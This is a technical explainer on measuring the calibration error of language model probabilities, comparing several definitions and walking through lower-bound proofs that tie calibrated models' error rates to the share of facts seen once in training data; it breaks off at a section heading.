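# Calibration error of language model probability estimates and the lower bounds proved for it

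## What a language model's probabilities are and what calibration asks of them

A language model is a computer program that, given a prompt such as a question, assigns a probability to every possible response. In ordinary use, it picks a response at random according to those probabilities. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are correct, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives probability 0.7 are correct. Calibration error measures how far a model is from this match. Theorists have shown that under certain conditions no training method brings the error to zero. For example, *Demystifying Uncertainty in LLMs* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound that depends on the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. To interpret such a result, readers need to know which of a model's probabilities it concerns and what kind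 of learning it covers.

### How a response gets its probability

A model works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, to give probabilities that add up to one. The model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the response.

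The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ for the tokens of the response. Then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \pi(y_l \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}).$$

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and a model assigns probability 0.25 to "It" as the first token, 0.8 to "'s" as the second, 0.9 to "Paris" as the third, and 0.9 to stopping there. The response "It's Paris" then has probability 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.16. The 0.25 lowers this probability the most, and it concerns how the sentence opens rather than which city is the capital. Longer responses also tend to have lower probabilities. A response of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a probability below 0.006.

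Training adjusts the network so that $\pi(y \mid x)$ comes close to $p(y \mid x)$, the target distribution from which the training text is drawn. A model with only this training is a base model. Developers usually tune it further on instructions, human preferences or rewards to produce a post-trained model.

### Likelihood, meaning and stated confidence

People use "the model's probability" for at least three different quantities. The product above is the likelihood of one exact string. For most purposes a reader cares about the answer and not its wording, so the string likelihood can mislead. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model may answer the France question with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If those strings have probabilities 0.50, 0.16 and 0.12, no single string has a probability above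 0.50, but the model names Paris at least 78% of the time.

The remedy is to add up the strings that mean the same thing. Let $B_x$ be a function that sorts every response to $x$ into a class of equivalent answers. The probability of class $k$ is

$$\Pr[B_x(y) = k] = \sum_{y \,:\, B_x(y) = k} \pi(y \mid x).$$

Researchers can't list all the strings, so they estimate the sum by sampling several responses, grouping them by meaning and counting the responses in each group. Nakkiran and colleagues have a second language model reduce each response to a short standard answer, then take the share of the most common answer as the first model's confidence. The grouping involves judgement. For example, Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, ask where a response like "probably heads" belongs when the outcomes of a coin toss are heads and tails.

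A user can also ask the model how confident it is and get a percentage or a phrase. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, offered seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and mapped them to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. The model generates a stated confidence such as "90%" token by token, like any other text, and nothing in the sampling procedure forces that figure to agree with the likelihood of the answer it accompanies. In a hybrid method called P(True), researchers show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability of the token for "true".

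Kim and Kang (2026) show in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* how far apart these quantities can be. They took answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they computed its token score. This score is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which removes the effect of length. After a bare question, the score averaged 0.149. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct, the same answers averaged 0.732. The average score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset with the bare question, and above it in all 20 with the longer prompt. In 8 of the 20, changing the prompt changed whether token scores or stated confidences were better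 calibrated. So a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies both the quantity and the prompt.

### Calibration is not accuracy

The standard example is a weather forecaster. She is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* states this condition for the long run. The long run matters because a single dry day after a 70% forecast is little evidence about her calibration.

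Höltgen (2026) observes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibration requires probabilities to match how many events in a set happen, but not to identify which ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first distinguishes rainy days from dry ones. A third forecaster says 75% before each rainy day and 25% before each dry one. She is miscalibrated, since it always rains when she says 75%, but her forecasts also separate rainy days from dry ones perfectly. Her average squared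 gap between forecast and outcome is 0.0625, compared with 0.25 for the constant forecaster, so she scores much better on this measure despite being miscalibrated.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a language model which gives every string the same probability has zero error on their measure of miscalibration, even though it encodes nothing about the language. In trained models, accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions. The base model chose the right option 62.8% of the time. The post-trained version, prompted in its chat format, reached 69.1%, but the average gap between its probabilities and the observed frequencies rose from 0.066 to 0.167.

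A biased coin shows why we should expect some conflict. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model that always answers "heads" is right on 70% of tosses. A model that answers "heads" with probability 0.7 and "tails" with probability 0.3 matches the coin's behaviour exactly, but is right on only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of tosses. Wagner and Abend use a similar coin to argue that a system built to give the best answer and a system built to mirror a distribution should have different output probabilities. They conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should ask the model to state it rather than read it from the token probabilities. That may be right in principle, but the stated probabilities are often poor in practice. For all six post-trained models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, stated percentages had a larger calibration error than P(True).

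### What a lower bound claims

One method that achieves a small error on a task is enough to show that such an error is possible. Proving a lower bound requires showing that, under certain assumptions, every method in some class has an error of at least a given amount, including methods that nobody has thought of yet.

In the simplest case, a forecaster must state the probability of heads before each of $T$ fair coin flips. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, note that the best strategy is to say one half every time. The number of heads will still rarely be exactly $T/2$. On average, the count misses $T/2$ by about 4 heads in 100 flips and about 40 in 10,000, and the miss grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. No forecaster can avoid a total error of that order, because past flips give no information about the next one.

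The error *per flip* fell from 0.04 to 0.004. A lower bound can hold for every forecaster and still allow the average error to shrink toward zero as data accumulate. By contrast, the lower bound that Li and colleagues claim falls with more data only if the share of facts seen once also falls.

Any such result depends heavily on its assumptions, including which situations it covers. Qiao and Valiant's main theorem is that some way of choosing the outcomes makes calibration hard for every forecaster. It doesn't follow that every sequence of outcomes is hard, and a year of unbroken rain is easy to forecast. It also matters whether a trivial method escapes the bound. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on false statements for any base model trained on error-free text. They point out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" never makes a false statement, and neither does one that only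 repeats training examples. Their bound still holds because it contains a term for miscalibration, so a model can avoid errors only if its probabilities fit the language badly. Finally, many bounds have the form "error is at least A minus B". When B exceeds A, such a bound is true but uninformative, since an error can't be negative anyway.

### Learning from a sample, from outcomes and from answers

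Most bounds for language models concern learning from a fixed sample. The learner receives $N$ pairs of prompts and responses, $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$, fits a distribution to them, and then has to handle new prompts. Statisticians call the task density estimation, and Li and colleagues call the setting non-interactive. The learner cannot learn a person's birthday if the sample neither states nor implies it.

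Sequential forecasting works like weather forecasting. The forecaster states a probability of rain, sees whether it rained, and then makes her next forecast, with no separate training stage. The theory often lets an adversary choose the weather in response to her past forecasts. Unlike a learner with a fixed sample, she can use feedback to offset earlier errors. If it has rained too often on her 50% days, she can say 50% again on a day that is sure to be dry, which brings the frequency of rain on those days closer to 50%. Qiao and Valiant contrast this with an ordinary classifier, which makes all its predictions in one batch and so can't use later ones to cover up earlier mistakes.

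A model can also ask questions during a dialogue. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to know the "present game minister of india", a post that does not exist under that name. The model asks whether the user means the current minister or a past one, and learns that the user wants the tenth. Here the network's parameters stay as they were and the reply simply becomes part of the prompt. That changes the target distribution too, because a clarified question has fewer acceptable answers than a vague one. A fall in error over the course of a dialogue is thus a different thing from a model learning a fact it lacked. (Interaction can take place in training as well: Kalai and colleagues cite a 2018 algorithm by Steve Hanneke and others that asks a human or other judge whether candidate outputs are valid and trains the model on the replies.)

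### Total variation distance

Comparing a model with its target requires a way to say how far apart two distributions are. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q) = \max_{A} |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 and a model gives heads probability 0.5. The two distributions differ by 0.2 on heads, by 0.2 on tails, and not at all on "either" or "neither", so the distance, which is the largest of these differences, is 0.2. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

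Li and colleagues define calibration error as a distance of this kind between $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ and $p(\cdot \mid x)$, averaged over prompts. This is a much stricter standard than the weather forecaster's. A model that matches its target exactly meets both standards, but a model can meet the forecaster's and still be far from its target. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each with one correct answer, and always gives 0.7 to one answer and 0.3 to the other. If the favoured answer is correct on 70 of the questions, the model is perfectly calibrated in the forecaster's sense. But the target puts probability 1 on the correct answer to each question, so the distance is 0.3 on those 70 questions and 0.7 on the other 30, an average of 0.42. To reduce that to zero, the model would have to give probability 1 to the correct answer every time.

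## Definitions of calibration error for language models

The model in the last example was perfectly calibrated by the weather forecaster's standard, yet its average total variation distance from the target was 0.42. Researchers have called both kinds of quantity "calibration error". Qiao (2026) notes in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* that there is no consensus on the right measure even for yes-or-no forecasts, and language adds further complications. The bounds for language models use about five definitions, which differ in their inputs and in what a value of zero means.

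The five definitions can give different errors for the same model. Suppose a prompt has ten equally plausible answers, exactly one of which is correct. The model has no information about which, so it gives each answer probability 0.1. The target distribution gives probability 1 to the correct answer and 0 to the other nine. The model's error is zero under four of the definitions and 0.9 out of a possible 1 under the fifth, the average distance that Li and colleagues use.

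### Expected calibration error

The input to expected calibration error is a collection of forecasts with their outcomes. Write $v$ for the probability that the model gives to an answer, and $o$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\,\big|\Pr(o = 1 \mid v) - v\big|\,\Big].$$

A language model's calibration error is the average gap, over all its answers, between the probability $v$ it gave an answer and the fraction of answers given $v$ that are correct. The error is zero when the two are equal at every probability the model uses.

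Calculating a language model's calibration error requires choosing which probability to use as $v$ (that of a string, that of a meaning, or a stated percentage) and which answers to count. In the ten-answer example, the expected calibration error is 0 whether all ten answers count or only the one the model samples. In the first case, one of the ten forecasts of 0.1 is correct. In the second, the sampled answer is rated 0.1 and is correct one time in ten.

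The formula is awkward to apply to real data. Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues point out in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* that when forecasts vary continuously, a sample will almost surely contain no value of $v$ more than once. The observed frequency at each value is then either 0 or 1. Consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. Her true error is 0, but the formula gives about 0.33 when applied to her record, however long the record is.

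The usual remedy is to sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ forecasts, with average forecast $\bar v_m$ and average outcome $\bar o_m$, the binned error is

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{bin}} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\bar o_m - \bar v_m\big|.$$

With binning, an error of zero means only that the forecasts in each bin are right on average, because errors within a bin can cancel. Foster and Hart's forecaster who says 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one has an error of 0.25 without bins. Her error is 0 with a single bin covering the whole range, because her average forecast is 50% and it rains on 50% of days.

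Expected calibration error can also change sharply when forecasts barely change, and more data doesn't fix this. Foster and Hart's constant forecaster, who says 50% every day, has an expected calibration error of 0. If she instead says 51% before each rainy day and 49% before each dry one, each forecast moves by only one percentage point, but her error rises to 0.49 because it always rains when she says 51% and never when she says 49%.

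Binning doesn't fix this reliably. With five bins of equal width, 49% and 51% both fall between 40% and 60%, and the binned error is 0. With ten bins, a boundary at 50% separates the two values, and the binned error is 0.49. Hu and colleagues cite several studies in which the number of bins had a large effect on the result, so a reported value means little unless the binning is reported too.

### Smooth calibration error and distance from calibration

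Theorists introduced measures without this jump. The most direct is the distance from calibration, which Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran proposed in 2023. It measures how far the forecasts would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. Let $f(x)$ be the forecast for input $x$ and let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of all perfectly calibrated forecasters for the same inputs and outcomes. Then

$$\mathrm{CalDist}(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,|f(x) - g(x)|\,\big].$$

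Qiao shows how to list the candidates for $g$ when the number of inputs is finite. Any division of the inputs into groups gives a calibrated forecaster, which assigns each input the frequency of positive outcomes in its group. Every calibrated forecaster arises from some such division. The distance from calibration is therefore the smallest distance between the model's forecasts and those of a forecaster built this way.

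For the forecaster who says 51% and 49%, grouping all days together gives a forecast of 50% every day. Each forecast moves by 0.01, so her distance from calibration is at most 0.01, while her expected calibration error is 0.49. In general, a forecaster's distance from calibration changes by no more than the average change in her forecasts.

The distance also never exceeds the unbinned expected calibration error. Replacing each forecast with the frequency observed when that forecast is given produces a calibrated forecaster, and the average size of the change is exactly the expected calibration error. Another correction may be smaller on average, as it is here.

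The drawback is that the distance depends on which inputs the forecaster can tell apart, and a list of forecasts and outcomes doesn't contain that information. Even with complete information, Qiao proves, computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method exists unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. Hu and colleagues use a relaxed version called the lower distance to calibration. It takes only pairs $(v, o)$ as input, and pairs each forecast $v$ with a corrected forecast $u$, which may be random:

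$$\underline{\mathrm{dCE}} = \inf \mathbb{E}\big[\,|u - v|\,\big] \quad \text{such that} \quad \Pr(o = 1 \mid u) = u.$$

Smooth calibration error reaches nearly the same place by another route. Qiao credits it to Kakade and Foster. It also takes pairs $(v, o)$, and its formula is

$$\mathrm{smCE} = \sup_{w}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(o - v)\,w(v)\big],$$

where $w$ ranges over functions from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,1]$ that are Lipschitz, meaning here that $w(v)$ never changes by more than $v$ does. The function $w$ assigns a weight to each forecast level, and the supremum picks the weights that expose the most error.

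The Lipschitz condition prevents the jump. Without it, the best choice would be $w = 1$ where outcomes occur more often than forecast and $w = -1$ where they occur less often, and the formula would give the expected calibration error. For the forecaster who says 51% and 49%, $w$ would be 1 at 0.51 and −1 at 0.49, for a total of 0.49. A Lipschitz $w$ can differ by at most 0.02 between those two forecasts, so the total falls to 0.0049.

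Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Błasiok and others that smooth calibration error and the lower distance are always within a constant factor of each other. The choice between them is mostly about convenience, and smooth calibration error is easier to compute.

Like unbinned expected calibration error, all of these measures are zero exactly when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. They differ only in how they score miscalibrated forecasts. In the ten-answer example, every forecast is 0.1 and the frequency is 0.1, so the weighted total is $w(0.1) \times (0.1 - 0.1) = 0$ for every $w$. No forecast has to move to become calibrated either, so both measures are 0.

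### Calibration for generative models

The measures so far compare forecasts with right-or-wrong outcomes. A language model generates text, so it is natural to compare it with a distribution of text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) adapts calibration to this case. Its definition takes two distributions, the target $p$ and the model $\pi$, over a finite set $Y$ of pieces of information rather than strings. The basic setting has no prompts.

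They group the items by the probability that the model gives them. Let $B_z$ be the set of all $y$ with $\pi(y) = z$. The model is calibrated if, for every $z$ that it uses, the items in $B_z$ have an average probability of $z$ under the target. Equivalently, the model's total probability on each group equals the target's. The miscalibration is

$$\mathrm{Mis}_\infty = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{z} \big|\,p(B_z) - \pi(B_z)\,\big|.$$

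Suppose the target gives four statements probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model gives them 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Grouping the statements by the model's probabilities puts the first two in one group and the last two in another. The target and the model both give these groups total probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the model's miscalibration is 0, even though every individual probability is wrong and the total variation distance from the target is 0.2. A model calibrated in this sense gives each statement the average of the target's probabilities over its group. If there is only one group, the model is uniform, and it is calibrated whatever the target is.

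That covers the ten-answer example, if $Y$ is the set of ten answers. All ten are in the group $B_{0.1}$. The target and the model both give this group probability 1, so the miscalibration is 0.

This definition and the forecaster's agree on whether a model is calibrated if each prompt has one correct answer and the target always gives it. They can disagree when several answers are correct, because Kalai and Vempala's condition concerns how often a statement occurs in the language, while the forecaster's concerns how often it is true. Suppose the prompt is "Name a moon of Mars", and both the target and the model give "Phobos" half the time and "Deimos" half the time. The model matches the target exactly, so $\mathrm{Mis}_\infty$ is 0. But both answers are correct, so answers given probability 0.5 are right 100% of the time, and the expected calibration error is 0.5.

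Kalai and Vempala also define a binned version, $\mathrm{Mis}_b$, which divides the items into $b$ bins by the model's probability, so that each bin holds roughly the same share of what the model generates. The score is the total variation distance between the model and a copy of the target averaged within each bin. With too few bins, even a perfect model can score above 0. If $b = 1$, averaging makes the target uniform, so a model that copies the four-statement target perfectly scores 0.2. Kalai and Vempala note that adding bins can raise or lower the score. They also give an alternative that uses bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale and compares only the totals in each bin, so a perfect copy always scores 0.

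### Threshold calibration error

Kalai and colleagues need much less than this for their bound on false statements. They require the model and the target to agree on the total probability of one particular set of responses. Let $\mathcal{E}_x$ be the set of plausible but invalid responses to prompt $x$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of prompts. The threshold is

$$t = \frac{1}{\min_x |\mathcal{E}_x|},$$

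and $A$ is the set of all pairs $(x, y)$ with $\pi(y \mid x) > t$. The threshold calibration error is

$$\delta = \big|\,\pi(A) - p(A)\,\big|,$$

where $\pi(A)$ is the probability that a prompt drawn from $\mu$ and a response drawn from the model land in $A$, and $p(A)$ is the same for a response drawn from the target. The inputs are the model, the target, the prompt distribution and the number of invalid responses. The threshold is low when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates, so $t$ is 1/364, or about 0.0027.

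δ is zero when the model puts as much probability on responses above the threshold as the target does. For example, if 70% of the model's responses land above the threshold, δ is zero when 70% of the target's responses land in the same set.

Kalai and colleagues use Dawid's example of a weather forecaster to explain how weak a measure δ is. At a minimum, her average forecast could be required to match the overall frequency of rain. One could also require a match on the days when her forecast is above some value $t$. Dawid required a match at every forecast level separately. δ corresponds to the requirement at a single $t$, so Kalai and colleagues describe it as weaker than expected calibration error.

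In the ten-answer example there are nine wrong answers, so the threshold is 1/9, or about 0.111. No answer has a probability above that, so the set $A$ is empty, both the model and the target give it probability 0, and δ is 0. The exact threshold doesn't matter here. If it were 0.09, all ten answers would be in $A$, both distributions would give the set probability 1, and δ would still be 0.

δ is large for a model that is confidently wrong. Suppose the model instead gives 0.55 to one of the wrong answers and 0.05 to each of the others. Now $A$ contains that wrong answer alone. The model gives it 0.55, the target gives it 0, and δ is 0.55.

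### Average distance from the target

Li and colleagues introduce calibration with the weather forecaster, but their formal definition is the average distance from the target:

$$\mathrm{Cal}(\pi, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\Big[\,d\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x),\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

$d$ is either total variation distance or Jensen–Shannon divergence. The definition requires both full distributions for every prompt. The target can't be observed in practice, so the experiments with trained models use a substitute built from graded answers.

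Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi + p)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(\pi, p) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y \pi(y) \log_2 \frac{\pi(y)}{m(y)} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y p(y) \log_2 \frac{p(y)}{m(y)}.$$

With logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no outcome, like total variation distance.

There is no grouping anywhere in this definition. It compares the two distributions answer by answer, so a value of zero means that the model gives every response exactly its target probability, on essentially every prompt. In the ten-answer example the model is 0.9 too low on the correct answer and 0.1 too high on each of the nine wrong ones:

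$$d_{\mathrm{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9 + 9 \times 0.1) = 0.9.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.76. By either choice of $d$, a model that the other definitions treat as flawless has a large error.

### How the measures relate

δ, $\mathrm{Mis}_\infty$ and total variation distance are all differences between the probabilities that the model and the target give to some event. For δ the event is fixed: the response's probability is above the threshold. For $\mathrm{Mis}_\infty$ it is the worst event that can be put together from whole groups of equally rated responses. For total variation distance it is the worst event of any kind. Every event of the first type is also of the second, and every event of the second is also of the third, so the values can only increase:

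$$\delta \;\le\; \mathrm{Mis}_\infty \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x[d_{\mathrm{TV}}] \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{JS}]}.$$

For models that take prompts, $\mathrm{Mis}_\infty$ here groups prompt-response pairs by $\pi(y \mid x)$ and weights each pair by how common its prompt is. Li and colleagues prove the parts of this chain that involve δ, total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence.

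A proof that δ is at least 0.4 also shows that the average total variation distance is at least 0.4. Because of the square root, it guarantees only that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at least 0.4²/2, or 0.08. A lower bound on either of these quantities does not imply a positive lower bound on δ. For example, the ten-answer model has a total variation distance of 0.9 but a δ of 0.

Variations on the example show how differently the measures can rank models. Suppose there are many prompts, each with ten plausible answers, one of which is correct. On each prompt, every model below except the uniform one gives one answer the highest probability and divides the remaining probability equally among the other nine. The table gives the expected calibration error of this top answer, or of a randomly picked answer for the uniform model.

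| Model | ECE | $\mathrm{Mis}_\infty$ | δ | Average TV | Average JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0.1 to every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.76 |
| Gives its favourite 0.55; the favourite is right on 55% of prompts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.675 | 0.53 |
| Gives its favourite 0.6 on half the prompts (right on 80% of them) and 0.8 on the other half (right on 60%) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.40 |
| Gives its favourite 1; the favourite is right on 55% of prompts | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.45 |

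The model that uses 0.6 and 0.8 is underconfident on half the prompts and overconfident on the other half. The two errors cancel above the threshold, so they don't affect δ, but they do increase expected calibration error.

The more important comparison is between the two models whose most probable answer is right on 55% of prompts. The model that assigns certainty to its answer is badly overconfident, yet it is closer to the target than the perfectly calibrated model by both total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence. Reducing "calibration error" in Li and colleagues' sense could therefore make a model's probabilities less trustworthy in the ordinary sense.

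When a prompt has exactly one correct answer and the target always gives it, the total variation distance between the model and the target is 1 minus the probability that the model gives that answer. The distance therefore equals the error rate, which is the probability that a sampled response is wrong. Li and colleagues treat the error rate as a separate quantity and call it aleatoric uncertainty. More generally, the distance is never smaller than the error rate, because the target gives invalid responses no probability. The distance is zero only if the model never makes an error and, where several answers are valid, gives them in the same proportions as the target.

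The average distance is therefore best read as a density-estimation error, a measure of how well the model has learned the target distribution. Li and colleagues call it a measure of "density-estimation mismatch". Zero distance implies calibration, since $\mathrm{Mis}_\infty$ and δ must then also be zero by the chain of inequalities. Expected calibration error is also zero if each prompt has one correct answer, but not in cases like the moons of Mars, where a perfect copy of the target gives 0.5 to answers that are always right. Calibration does not imply zero distance, since the uniform model is calibrated but almost as far from the target as a model can be.

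A positive lower bound on the average distance thus doesn't show whether the model's probabilities match frequencies, but a positive lower bound on δ would show that they don't, since δ can't be positive for a model with $\mathrm{Mis}_\infty = 0$. Li and colleagues use Cal for the average distance in their main text and for the threshold gap δ in the appendix that proves their theorem.

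## Proof that a calibrated model makes errors on facts seen once

Li and colleagues build their bound on earlier theorems about false statements. Kalai and Vempala proved a theorem for models that generate text without a prompt, and Kalai and colleagues later proved a more general one that covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. Under both theorems, a calibrated model's error rate on arbitrary facts can't be much below the monofact rate, which is the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples.

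In the proofs, the unavoidable errors concern facts the model never saw, not facts it saw once. The facts seen once matter because their number indicates how much is missing from the training data.

### Good–Turing estimation

Suppose a corpus contains ten sentences that state someone's birthday. Four are about Einstein, two are about Marie Curie, and four other people have one each. The probability that the next such sentence will be about someone new is clearly above zero, but estimating it from the observed frequencies gives zero, because no such person has appeared yet.

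The Good–Turing estimate is the number of items that occur exactly once divided by the sample size, or 4/10 here. Einstein and Curie each appear in more than one sentence, but the other four people appear in only one each. Four of the ten sentences would therefore have introduced a new person to someone who had read only the other nine, and the next sentence should do so about as often.

The argument can be made exact. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of item $y$, let $G_N$ be the Good–Turing estimate from $N$ independent draws, and let $M_N$ be the missing mass, the total probability of the items that those draws lack. Item $y$ occurs exactly once with probability $N p(y)(1-p(y))^{N-1}$, so

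$$\mathbb{E}[G_N] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_y N\,p(y)\,(1-p(y))^{N-1} = \sum_y p(y)\,(1-p(y))^{N-1} = \mathbb{E}[M_{N-1}].$$

The last step holds because $(1-p(y))^{N-1}$ is the probability that $N-1$ draws all miss $y$. The expected estimate therefore equals the expected missing mass for a sample with one item fewer. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, trace the estimator's form and properties to this identity. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, show that adding the last item changes the expected missing mass by at most $1/N$. For example, with 1,000 equally common people and 1,000 sentences, the expected estimate is 0.3681 and the expected missing mass is 0.3677.

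According to McAllester and Schapire, Alan Turing developed the method during the Second World War while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. Operators chose three-letter sequences from a book and tended to pick entries that someone had already used, such as one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current entry had been used before. I. J. Good, who worked with him, published the analysis in 1953.

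A single sample can be unrepresentative, but the risk is small for large $N$, whatever the distribution. Kalai and colleagues use a guarantee due to McAllester and Ortiz, under which, with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

$$|M_N - G_N| \le \frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}.$$

For a million examples and a 1% chance of failure, the right-hand side is 0.006. No other estimator could do much better than Good–Turing in the worst case. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case expected squared error of Good–Turing is between $0.608/N$ and $0.618/N$, and that of any estimator is at least $0.25/N$.

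These guarantees concern absolute error. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no estimator achieves a small percentage error for every distribution. For example, a sample of a thousand will usually look the same whether the missing mass is one in a million or one in a hundred million. The theorems about language models still hold because they need only absolute accuracy, but they are informative only when the monofact rate is well above the sampling error.

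### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

Kalai and Vempala consider a large finite set $Y$ of "factoids", specific pieces of information that could be true or false. Their main example is a post about who ate what, when, where and why. Each training document contains at most one factoid, and every factoid in the training data is true. Let $F$ be the set of true factoids and $H$ the set of false ones. The model generates text without a prompt, so its error rate is $\pi(H)$, the total probability it gives to false factoids.

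A random draw first determines which factoids are true and how often each appears in the language. The learner then receives $N$ documents from the resulting target distribution $p$. Without the initial draw, no bound could hold, because a learner might have the right answers built in.

The theorem has two conditions:

- **Sparsity.** False factoids outnumber true ones by a factor of at least $e^s$, so $|F| \le e^{-s}|H|$.
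- **Regularity.** Given the training data, every factoid absent from the data is equally likely to be true, and has the same expected probability under the target.

One way to satisfy regularity is to choose the true factoids at random and assign them frequencies in random order. The frequencies can be very unequal.

Under these conditions, any learning algorithm produces a model that satisfies, with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

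$$\pi(H) \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis}_b(\pi, p) - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\gamma} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\gamma)}{N}}.$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the monofact rate and $\mathrm{Mis}_b$ is Kalai and Vempala's binned miscalibration. At 99% confidence the last two terms are $300e^{-s}$ and about $6.2/\sqrt{N}$.

The proof uses the probability the model assigns to $U$, the set of factoids absent from the training data. Let $q$ be the target distribution with its probabilities averaged within each of the model's bins.

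1. The model and $q$ differ by $\mathrm{Mis}_b$ in total variation distance. Therefore $\pi(U) \ge q(U) - \mathrm{Mis}_b$.
2. The averaging may have moved some probability from unseen factoids to seen ones in the same bin. Regularity spreads the missing mass over the whole of $U$ in expectation, and the seen factoids are few by comparison, so the expected loss is at most $e^{-s}$. Up to that loss, $q(U)$ is at least $p(U)$, the missing mass.
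3. Some of the unseen factoids that the model generates will happen to be true. The model can't favour these, because the training data don't distinguish them from the false ones. Whatever the model does, the expected probability that it gives to unseen truths is at most $e^{-s}$.

Together, these results show that $\pi(H)$ falls short of $p(U) - \mathrm{Mis}_b$ by at most $2e^{-s}$ in expectation. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, turns this into a bound that holds with high probability and introduces the division by $\gamma$. Good–Turing estimation then lets us replace the missing mass, which we can't observe, with the observable monofact rate.

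That division weakens the bound considerably for some kinds of facts. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each correct one, $e^{-s}$ is about 1/364. At 99% confidence, the sparsity term is then 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is uninformative unless the monofact rate exceeds that. Accepting a 10% chance of failure lowers the term to 0.08. The bound is much stronger for lunches or citations, where false possibilities vastly outnumber true ones.

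Strict regularity is also hard to satisfy. If a document reports what someone ate on Tuesday, every alternative for that meal becomes false, and the remaining unseen factoids become more likely than average. Kalai and Vempala therefore prove a relaxed version in which no unseen factoid is more than $r$ times as likely as the average one. This relaxation multiplies the sparsity term by $r$. The bound is still weak if people are predictable. If someone eats the same lunch in the same place every day, a learner can infer Wednesday's lunch from Tuesday's, so $r$ is very large.

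The theorem applies separately to each type of fact, and monofact rates can differ greatly between types. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about people's meals occur only once, in which case a calibrated model would be wrong in about half of the meal posts it generates. But titles of academic articles tend to appear many times, in CVs, on institutional web pages and in publication indexes, so their monofact rate should be low. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why language models invent references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as limited model capacity.

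### Turning a language model into a classifier

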